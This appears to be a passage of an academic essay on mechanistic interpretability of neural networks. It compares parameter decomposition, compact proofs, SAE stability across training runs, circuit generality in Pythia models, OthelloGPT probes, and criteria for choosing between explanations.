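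### Dividing up the weights

An SAE describes a network's activations but not the calculations that produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the same idea to the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. They measure a component's simplicity by its rank, which is the number of independent directions a table of weights can read from or write to. A rank-one component, for example, reads one direction and writes one direction. For each input, the method minimises a smoother proxy for the total rank of the active components across all layers.

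One example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that encode this fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers but still form a single component. Deleting that component should change the network's answers about the sky but not its other answers.

The toy network's first layer can be divided in this way into one component that compares the shapes and another that compares the faces. They add up to the layer's weights, each has rank one, and the second can be deleted whenever the faces match. But four components, one for each neuron, do equally well. These also add up to the weights and have rank one, and when the faces differ, only one of a₃ and a₄ is active, so one component is again enough. The three properties therefore don't determine whether this layer contains two comparisons or four neurons.

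Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons and one that spreads each function over several layers. The method found the right components in all three, with only small errors. However, it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings, including how many components are allowed to be active. It also estimates how much each component matters, because testing every combination would take far too long.

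In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) list stochastic parameter decomposition among recent methods that have shortened descriptions of networks. They add that researchers have paid much less attention to whether people can understand the resulting parts.

### Shorter proofs

We can avoid choosing a code by asking what an explanation lets us prove. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The researchers found that each model attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies whatever it attends to.

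They then used this explanation to prove that each model has at least a certain accuracy. The proofs rely on a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum from the model's weights, and the length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover some part of the model, the proof has to assume that this part behaves as badly as possible. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

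| Proof | How it works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the fact that attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder estimates | Combines the worst cases of different parts less carefully | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

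The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. But the shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, so a proof that draws on more of the explanation isn't better in every respect. To isolate the quality of the explanation, Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length. Some of these assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. The better a model fit this assumption, the stronger the guarantee tended to be. Even in the clearest case, fit accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in guarantees between models.

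Unlike the three measures at the start, this method measures how much work an instruction takes to carry out. "Run the model on every list" is a very short instruction, so brute force would do well by program length, but it does badly here. Measuring work seems closer to what people want from an explanation, since an account that is short to state but takes 2⁴⁷ steps to use isn't much help.

The main limitation is noise. Each part of a model differs slightly from the explanation, and in practice these differences mostly cancel out. But a proof must allow for them all adding up unless someone can show why they don't, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason. Some of their shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that it is hard to prove that the noise cancels out.

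Later researchers used the method on harder tasks. It produced the guarantees that favoured the fuller account in the dispute over shuffling, and *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* reports that their proofs were also shorter. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper predicts that crosscoders will suit such proofs better than SAEs. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it shares entries between layers, so a proof doesn't need a new vocabulary for each layer.

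### Should the alignment map count?

An algorithm makes no claim about a network until someone adds an alignment map, so it is reasonable to treat the map as part of the account and to include its length. On this view, the total cost is the length of the algorithm, plus the length of the map, plus the length of a list of corrections for the cases where the network and the algorithm disagree. (How many corrections are worth accepting for a shorter account is a separate question.)

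Counting the complexity of both the algorithm and the map prevents two opposite tricks. One is to make a short algorithm fit any network by moving all the complexity into the map, as in the triviality theorem. The other is to leave all the complexity in the algorithm, making it as long as the circuit it explains. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself under a map that changes nothing, though this interpretation is "not very useful".

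We can also compare an account's total with the number of bits needed to list the results. Each of the toy network's 256 swaps for the face comparison has a yes-or-no result, so the list takes 256 bits. A flexible map with 100 weights would take 800 bits at 8 bits each, so for those swaps alone, the list is shorter. With more inputs, though, the map can save more bits than its weights take up, just as dictionary B does. This is a problem because the same is true of the flexible maps that made some untrained networks pass swap tests on new inputs.

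Measuring how much training shortens the map would help. If an untrained copy of the network needs a long map and the trained network needs a short one, training has probably put some of the solution into the network. The Pythia results fit this pattern, since simpler maps were enough later in training. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In the earlier dispute about probes, researchers found only partial answers. Some tested whether a probe could memorise its answers, others reported accuracy at each level of complexity, and others measured probes by description length.

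Counting the map's length toward an account's complexity also fails to exclude parasite features. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on Llama's sums were all of the same kind, so they take roughly the same number of bits to write down. The map that shifts the answer by 10, as a real carry would, is therefore no simpler than the one that shifts it by 7.

Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe the network's components and the length needed to relate them to concepts the reader already has. Compressing a network improves the explanation only if it reduces the first length by more than it increases the second. This rule is sensible and explains why a very short description can still be hard to understand, but nobody knows how to measure the second length directly. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives shorter descriptions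 to the kinds of components we expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They acknowledge that this builds in a preference from the start, much as people who grew up with the word "green" prefer it to "grue".

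## How general should an explanation be, and at what level?

The larger of the two dictionaries was worth its extra length only to someone with about 19 million inputs to describe. We therefore can't judge whether an account is economical until we know how much it has to cover. An account of a network can be general in four ways:

| Generality over | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The account holds for inputs nobody had tried | The three-step algorithm still works with arrows in place of faces |
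| Tasks within one model | One part of the account helps explain several abilities | The same attention heads help to complete names and dates |
| Models and training runs | The account holds for networks of other sizes or with other starting weights | Two separately trained networks both compare the pairs first |
| Stages of training | The account stays true as training continues | A circuit found halfway through training still works at the end |

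An explanation can be general across inputs without being general across networks, and vice versa. The toy network's list of weights predicts its output for every input, but it is true of no other network, and one more step of training would make it false. "It compares each pair, then compares the results" might be true of a thousand networks that all fail on arrows.

The induction head is the best-known case of generality across tasks. It detects an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever came next. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) lists these heads among the components that support both the name task and completing date ranges. But most circuit studies cover one task at a time, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give circuits and SAEs their lowest mark for unification.

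### Explaining two answers together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how well an explanation E connects separate observations x₁ to xₙ by comparing two probabilities:

CoEx(E) = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

This quantity, co-explanation, is positive when E makes the observations more probable together than the product of their separate probabilities. Unification, Unif(E), is the average co-explanation over the data we should expect if E were true, so it depends only on E, not on the actual observations.

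Suppose we show the toy network a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown, then swap the faces and ask again. Both answers are "yes". We can compare three accounts in bits, using base-2 logarithms. "Coin toss" treats each answer as a separate fifty-fifty guess. "Order doesn't matter" says that the two answers always agree, but not what they will be. "Three steps" is the usual algorithm.

| Account | Probability of two "yes" answers | Separate probabilities multiplied | Co-explanation |
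|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| Order doesn't matter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| Three steps | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Unification has the same values here. The two measures differ for an account that allows unlikely outcomes, such as one in which the answers agree nine times out of ten. Its co-explanation is 0.85 bits if both answers are "yes" and −2.3 bits if they disagree, but its unification is 0.53 bits either way.

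The three-step algorithm's score of zero is awkward, because the algorithm covers both answers with one rule, which is what Kitcher meant by unification. It scores zero because it already makes each answer certain, so knowing one answer can't make the other more likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise the complete record of a network's calculations for treating every input independently, yet their formula gives the record and the algorithm the same score. The formula seems to measure how far an account depends on links between observations. That is useful to know about an incomplete account, but it's no reason to prefer "order doesn't matter" to the algorithm.

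The formulas are more useful against a common objection to generality, which is that anyone can get it by being vague. "The network extracts the relevant information and uses it to answer" is true of every network that works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an account's precision as the average log-probability it would give the data if it were true, and precision splits into two parts:

Precision = Power + Unification

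Power is the part of precision that comes from predicting each observation by itself. The coin toss has a precision of −2 bits (−2 + 0), "order doesn't matter" has −1 (−2 + 1), and the algorithm has 0, the maximum. The vague account leaves all four pairs of answers open, so it does no better than the coin toss however many networks it fits. "Order doesn't matter" also fits many networks and doesn't help predict either answer alone, but it rules out half the possible pairs. An account can therefore leave out a lot of detail without being vague. But this reply needs probabilities, and researchers mostly describe circuits in words. A phrase like "handles syntax" can seem to have predicted almost any result.

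### Marr's levels and a pigeon

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, perhaps decimal, and adds the last digits first, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. For the equality task, the levels would be the rule for a correct answer, the three-step algorithm, and the weights and neurons.

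Marr thought that an explanation of how birds fly should start with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. He et al. observe that interpretability researchers have mostly done the opposite, concentrating on implementation and neglecting what function a behaviour serves. They want work at all three of Marr's levels, with each study stating which level it addresses. This is good advice for a research programme, but someone with a particular question still has to choose a level.

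The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a principle, called proportionality, for choosing how specific a cause to cite. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored blue. "Because it was red" has the right level of generality. Woodward put the idea in terms of interventions, so that a good choice of cause draws every distinction that makes a difference to the effect, and no others.

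Applied to the toy network, the principle picks a different vocabulary for each of these questions:

| Question | Proportional answer | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the output for two diamonds, a smile and a frown 0.01 and not 0.02? | One of the last weights is −0.99 and not −0.98 | Weights |
| Why does silencing b₂ turn that "no" into "yes", when silencing b₄ doesn't? | Only b₂ was pushing the output towards "no" | Neurons |
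| Why does swapping the faces never matter? | The next layer receives only a₃ + a₄ | Directions |
| Why does another network with quite different weights give the same answers? | It makes the same three comparisons | Algorithm |
| Why does setting a₃ to 1 make the network reject two diamonds and two smiles? | It now represents the faces as different | Representation |

In the last case, setting a₃ to 0.5 or a₄ to 1 would have had the same effect, so citing the exact value of a₃ is too specific, like citing scarlet. Proportionality doesn't always call for a more abstract explanation, though. The three-step algorithm has no bearing on the size of the output, so it can't answer the question about 0.01. The answer about the other network might be false. If that network had memorised its answers, the two networks would share nothing more specific than having learned the same task.

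Proportionality also depends on which alternatives we consider. In a laboratory where everything is either scarlet or blue, "scarlet" and "red" pick out the same objects, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, whether an account of the toy network's answers needs b₃ and b₄ depends on whether we allow half-smiles. So we have to decide how general an explanation should be before we can tell which details are superfluous. If it should hold across training runs, we also need to find out what varies between them.

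### What recurs when training is repeated

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each for one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the entries appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

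Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry within about 45 degrees of it. On average, an entry reappeared in three-quarters of the other runs. About 52 per cent of entries were stable, appearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, appearing in at most 5 per cent. Training longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

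The unstable entries have less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to compensate for unstable entries being active less often, and predictions still worsened much less than when they removed stable ones. Unstable entries also tend to respond to superficial things. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their automatically written descriptions, against 11 per cent for stable entries.

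But they aren't just noise, because the regions of activation space they occupy do recur. In the toy network, for example, one dictionary might describe the face neurons with the axes a₃ and a₄, and another with axes rotated by 45 degrees. If matching entries had to be less than 45 degrees apart, no entry in one would match any entry in the other, yet both describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, and the 20 in only about a quarter.

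This shows that a shared region is enough to produce unstable entries, but not that it produces all of them in GPT-2. The regions in GPT-2 are also far larger than a plane, with about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole layer by one measure, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. A classifier provides better evidence that the regions are distinctive. It learned to recognise unstable entries in one run by their directions, and did almost as well on other runs.

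Stability is useful as a test because labels can't replace it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labels could still score well, but very few entries recurred. Nor is stability sufficient. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable entries, but it reproduced 83 per cent of the variation in the activations where the main type reproduced 89. (Pooling entries from several runs and keeping the ones that recur avoids most of this cost.)

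All these runs used one fixed model, so they show how much a description depends on the instrument, but not whether separately trained models resemble one another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways in which two models' components might correspond: they might do the same job, develop at the same time, sit in the same place, connect to similar neighbours, or have similar weights.

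Trott examined nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia model, looking for heads that attend to the previous word. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in models of every size. Their location varied much more. In the smallest models, for example, they sometimes emerged in the third layer and sometimes in the fourth. The claim that a previous-word head forms at around step 1,000 therefore generalises, unlike the claim that head 2 in layer 3 attends to the previous word. The growth curves of different runs had correlations of 0.95 or more, but any two quantities that start low and rise once during training will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is stronger evidence that the runs develop alike. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

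### New parts, same algorithm

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights as they trained on 300 billion tokens. Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as Thursday and Friday, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer began performing it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

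To find out whether the algorithm for the name task had changed too, they worked out its three steps in the finished model. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this on, and a last group copies the right name or suppresses the wrong one. Then, in earlier versions of the model, they disabled the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by that of disabling everything that could have fed into the step. Once the circuit had formed, this ratio was stable and generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last group of heads. Larger models gave similar results, though they also used a type of head that the 160-million-weight model did not use.

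In these models, a description of the algorithm generalises better across training stages and model sizes than a list of heads does. Hu and colleagues conclude from such cases that if the parts keep changing while their organisation persists, researchers should reconsider whether individual parts were the right thing to study.

The evidence has some gaps. Tigges and colleagues checked whether the steps they already knew about still mattered, which wouldn't reveal a second algorithm running alongside them. Circuits also tended to be larger in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, but there were so few models that the weakest correlation could be due to chance. Some of the apparent turnover in whole circuits may come from the search method, since different searches on the same unchanged model also find different circuits. The tasks were also simple enough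 for small models to do, so there may be little room for more than one good algorithm.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Tigges and colleagues had to work out the algorithm before they could look for it elsewhere. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to skip that step. They treat two algorithms as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make a variant of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then test whether each network's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other.

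If the networks use different algorithms, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they use the same one, it should be a toss-up. Each round makes two comparisons, one per network. With s the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant in n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if a network's own variant wins all 200, 0.5 if it wins 150, and 1 if it wins 100.

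Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six networks by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score reflects degrees of similarity, not just whether two algorithms are identical.

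They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. Earlier work had found that the heads that suppress repeated words make the right name less likely in GPT-2 and more likely in Pythia. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between the 410-million-weight Pythia model and the smallest GPT-2. A more serious worry is that models in one family learn from the same data, which could make their activations alike whatever algorithm they use for names. A pair of models from one family with different algorithms would be a better test.

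The method also works across tasks. In GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech had a congruity of 0.48 with predicting words in general. The figure was clearly higher for predicting full stops and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar. The tasks may therefore share mechanisms, though the researchers chose the groups of words by intuition.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how much two algorithms can differ, given how similar the activations are. The upper limit grows with the variety of networks that carry out each algorithm. The description "produce the right answer somehow" fits every network that succeeds, so at that level of abstraction, similar activations guarantee nothing about how similar the algorithms are. A more general description of an algorithm is therefore harder to confirm by this method. The method also depends partly on interpretation, because someone has to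 find each circuit before altering the parts outside it.

### Laws or a catalogue

In 1894 the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband contrasted nomothetic sciences, which look for general laws, with idiographic ones, which describe particular cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability to be more nomothetic. They compare listing every feature in a model to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how any evolved. Trott argues that even if researchers studied only the few models that matter, and software could find each new model's circuits automatically, they would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of all the results.

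Laws about trained networks are rare, and it may be easier to find laws about how networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". They expect it to relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. One of their examples is that a model's error follows a power law, falling as its size, data or computing power increases, although nobody can yet reliably predict how steep the curve will be.

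The size of training steps provides another example. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is ½sw², where s is the curvature. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w overshoots zero by more each time. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 21 multiplies w by −1.1 at every step. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the greatest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. Unlike in the one-weight example, the curvature varies across the error surface, and overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

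A law of this kind can explain details that the finished network can't, such as why a ReLU neuron has small incoming weights and large outgoing ones when larger incoming and smaller outgoing weights would give the same outputs. If training proceeds in very small steps, the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights (including any bias) minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant, so the starting values help determine which version training produces. In practice the steps are larger, and the law holds only approximately.

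That is still far from explaining why a network would sort a list rather than count duplicates. Simon and colleagues mostly describe aggregates such as total error, and they accept that a good theory will leave out a great deal. The proposal closest to mechanisms is that models learn skills in order of how often the data require them. Tigges and colleagues think this could explain why models of different sizes acquired the same abilities, and the same kinds of attention head, after similar amounts of training.

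However, the Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so researchers can't use those results to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. The models available for study also aren't a representative sample of possible models, as Trott points out, because their makers built them for particular commercial or scientific purposes. A regularity across the Pythia models might be a law about language models or a consequence of one training recipe. To find out which, researchers would need families of models trained in other ways, with their intermediate versions saved.

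## What should be done when the criteria disagree?

An account that holds for many networks usually leaves out details that matter in each one, so the criteria of generality and detail can favour different accounts of the same behaviour. Subject-verb agreement is a useful test case because researchers have explained it in several different terms. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should write "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

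### Five accounts of one verb

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to capture the main route by which Pythia-1B carries the subject's number to the verb. The same components worked for sentences with relative clauses and for Wikipedia text.

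*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses SAE features to explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, and paid raters found them easier to interpret than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes part of that comparison. Earlier researchers had measured neurons' contributions after the layer had mixed their activations. Measuring the activations before this step made the neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's importance made them as small as the SAE circuits. About 200 neurons then reproduced subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. This removes the SAE circuits' advantage in size, but people may still find SAE features easier to understand than neurons.

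The algorithmic account is that the model stores the subject's number, carries it to the position before the verb and picks the matching form. The account in terms of beliefs and goals is that the model believes the subject is plural and wants to write grammatically. In the table, "neurons" and "SAE features" stand for accounts of what individual parts respond to, and "circuit" stands for an account of the route from subject to verb:

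| Vocabulary | Not circular? | Testable? | Simple? | General? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Yes. Researchers pick them for their effect on the verb, but confirm it on new sentences | Yes. Silencing them should remove the agreement | Contested. Pythia-1B needs few, but each may have other jobs | Weak. Another training run has different neurons |
| SAE features | Yes, if someone has checked the labels on new text | Contested. Whatever the dictionary misses can excuse a failed prediction | Contested. The circuit is small, but the dictionary is large | Contested. Labels carry over to other networks, but entries vary between dictionaries |
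| Circuit | Yes. A model could get the verb right by another route | Yes. Cutting the route should make the model guess | Yes. One head carries most of the signal | Weak. The route changed during training |
| Algorithm | Yes. The right verb doesn't imply these steps | Contested. Swaps can also succeed for a false algorithm | Yes, if the alignment map is simple too | Contested. It fits every stage of training, but not some of the errors |
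| Beliefs and goals | Contested. The verb is often the only evidence | Weak. We can adjust the goal to save the belief | Contested. The sentence is short, but "believes" is hard to define | Yes. It covers anything that uses grammar, including people |

Only some of these disputes are about facts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest level, a decoder does better with the activations than without them. At the highest, an account based on the feature correctly predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. Experiments can show which level a feature has reached, but the level someone needs depends on their purpose. A company that wants a warning whenever its model writes about weapons may need only to read the topic reliably from the activations, whereas someone who asks why the model wrote "are" needs the highest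 level.

### Simplicity against accuracy

After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-1B chose the right verbs for 99.0 per cent of sentence pairs. By the end of training the figure had fallen to 94.8 per cent, and the errors came from sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject, such as "The key to the cabinets". The three-step algorithm doesn't account for these errors. Adding a fourth step, in which the second noun sometimes interferes with the choice of verb, would make the account more accurate but longer.

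An experiment could test the fourth step. If the step is right, replacing the second noun's plural signal with a singular one should correct the verb. But we can't determine by experiment whether the last 5 per cent of cases justify a longer account. A linguist who studies mistakes would want the fourth step, while someone who only wants to know how the model usually finds the verb could do without it.

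Yao and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they counted the neurons involved. They added neurons in order of importance until the group met two conditions: replacing its activations with averages removed at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping its activations had at least half the effect of changing the subject. A stricter cut-off would generally have given a longer list.

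### Generality against causal detail

Two attention heads controlled agreement in Pythia-1B early in training, and a different head did so later. The neurons at the subject's position changed less, and 18 of the 21 most important at step 18,000 were still among the most important at the end. An account that names specific heads is therefore true for only part of training, while the three-step algorithm seems to hold throughout.

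An account that names a specific head and a more general one that describes the algorithm can both be true, so the choice between them depends on the purpose. Someone altering the finished model has to know which head to change, but predicting whether the next model will learn subject-verb agreement requires knowing the algorithm, because that model may use another head. More evidence would help if we suspected that the general account covered more than one mechanism. For example, the early heads and the later one might pass on the subject's number in different forms, and "carries the number to the verb" would still be true of both.

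### Familiar concepts and the network's own

Grammatical number is a familiar concept, so researchers can easily label examples and test for it. But a network may not use the same concepts we do. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. The first researchers to study it trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Others later trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were over 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer, as Singh, Wen and colleagues recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

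A linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even when the network has all the information needed to determine it. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Ownership is then m = c × t, which is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. The colour is c = m × t, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum equals their product.

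Evidence settled this case because "mine" and "yours" are as easy to label as "black" and "white" once someone has thought of them. Other concepts may be harder to put into words. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that training favours information about squares that affect which moves are legal next, so OthelloGPT should represent the other squares less well. The model's concept may be closer to "whatever about the position matters for the next move" than to "the position on the board".

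Singh and colleagues tried to find a short rule for every neuron, such as "this square is empty, the next one along the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine". In layer 5, the rules accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then set the neurons for one pattern to zero and measured the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, this probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The rules therefore describe something the network uses, though other parts of the network must contribute a great deal.

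The remaining 1,135 neurons may follow rules with more conditions than the method allowed, or no rules at all, and further tests could show which. If a neuron needed a rule with forty conditions, a monitoring program could use that rule as it stands, but a person might learn more from a familiar concept that fits only roughly.

### Can a formula decide?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi gave four methods a high, middle or low mark for each of 14 virtues. One of the methods, clustering, sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats a typical member as a guide to the rest of its group. The marks for three of the virtues were:

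| Virtue | Clustering | SAEs | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | High | High | High | High |
| Tracing causes step by step | Low | Middle | High | High |
| Appeal to general laws | Low | Low | Low | Middle |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs promising because the method takes so many of the virtues into account. But each mark reflects how far a method rewards a virtue, so a method with high marks can still produce a poor explanation. Compact proofs also check explanations that come from elsewhere, so it is a little odd to grade them alongside clustering, which produces explanations.

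Adding up an explanation's scores would be a mistake, because some virtues are parts of others and would be counted twice. Power and unification are parts of precision, and the logarithm of accuracy is the sum of co-explanation and descriptiveness (how well an explanation predicts each observation separately).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't calculate a total, but the three virtues they rank highest strongly affect their verdicts. By their assessment, the complete record of a network's calculations has seven of the 14 virtues, and it counts as a bad explanation only because it lacks those three. They allow researchers to change these priorities to suit their aims, so researchers who use the table still have to choose a purpose.

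We could try to avoid weighting the criteria by discarding an account only when another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining accounts form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Of the four proofs about finding the largest number in a list, this rule discards only the one with cruder estimates, because another of about the same length gives a stronger guarantee. Brute force stays because its guarantee is the strongest, but the rule doesn't settle whether that guarantee justifies millions of times as much work as the cubic proof.

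The frontier also becomes less selective as criteria are added. If we ranked ten accounts at random on two independent criteria, about three would remain on the frontier on average. With four criteria about seven would remain, and with 14 practically all would. Whoever chooses the criteria therefore has a lot of influence over the result, as does whoever decides how to measure simplicity.

Gauderis and colleagues require every account to meet a minimum level of faithfulness, and then prefer the shortest one that does. Scientists with noisy data usually trade fit against length, because an account that fitted perfectly would include the noise. Gauderis and colleagues point out that we know a trained network exactly, so we can insist on the minimum instead. They also require an account to reproduce what each part of the network does, to within a set tolerance, as well as the final output.

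Whether we prefer the full toy network or the shorter account that leaves out b₃ and b₄ depends on the inputs we allow and the accuracy we require. Suppose we judge accuracy only by the answers. When every object is 0 or 1, the shorter account gets every answer right, so we prefer it whatever the tolerance. If objects can also be 0.5, it gets 65 of the 81 possible inputs right, or 80 per cent. We still prefer it if we require 75 per cent, but we prefer the full network if we require 90.

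Gauderis and colleagues openly leave the threshold, the measure of error and the choice of data to the user. The user still has to weigh simplicity against accuracy, but can do so before seeing the candidate explanations. That makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit a favourite explanation, which seems a good reason to prefer this procedure to a table of scores.

### Does a network have joints?

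A realist could object that these procedures give us too much choice. On this view, a network has joints, as Sharkey and colleagues' phrase suggests, and the best account divides it there. Williams and colleagues find the same assumption in a review of the field, which describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features".

Pluralists reply that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, depending on the question.

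Realists and pluralists interpret the same results differently. When a larger dictionary splits one entry into several, a realist suspects a flaw in the method, while a pluralist sees a finer description that may suit some purposes. Even the word "feature" is disputed, since it can mean a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a component of a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

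Realists and pluralists should also expect different results from future experiments. If realists are right, separately trained dictionaries should agree more as methods improve, and the parts that best explain a network's judgements should also be good for controlling it. Pluralists expect the best parts to keep varying with the purpose. Radwan's sentiment direction, which Qwen needed for judging reviews but which didn't control its writing, gives pluralists some support. (A realist could answer that the method had found the wrong direction.)

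*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) offers some support to both sides. It describes a method for splitting classifiers into separate parts while preserving their decisions. The method works in some cases but fails on AG News, a collection of news articles, so whether a network can be split cleanly depends on the network and the task as well as the method. A realist would expect this. But the failures occur where different classes share features, which suggests that some networks have no natural divisions of this kind.

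Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may want a single explanation partly because they like one coherent story and find ambiguity uncomfortable. One option they mention is to require only that an explanation help us predict or control the network, not that it be unique. The hardest case for realists is a network that divides equally well in two ways, as the toy network's first layer divides into two comparisons or four neurons. A realist has to expect that some further fact will favour one division, while a pluralist can accept that none will.

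### Real patterns

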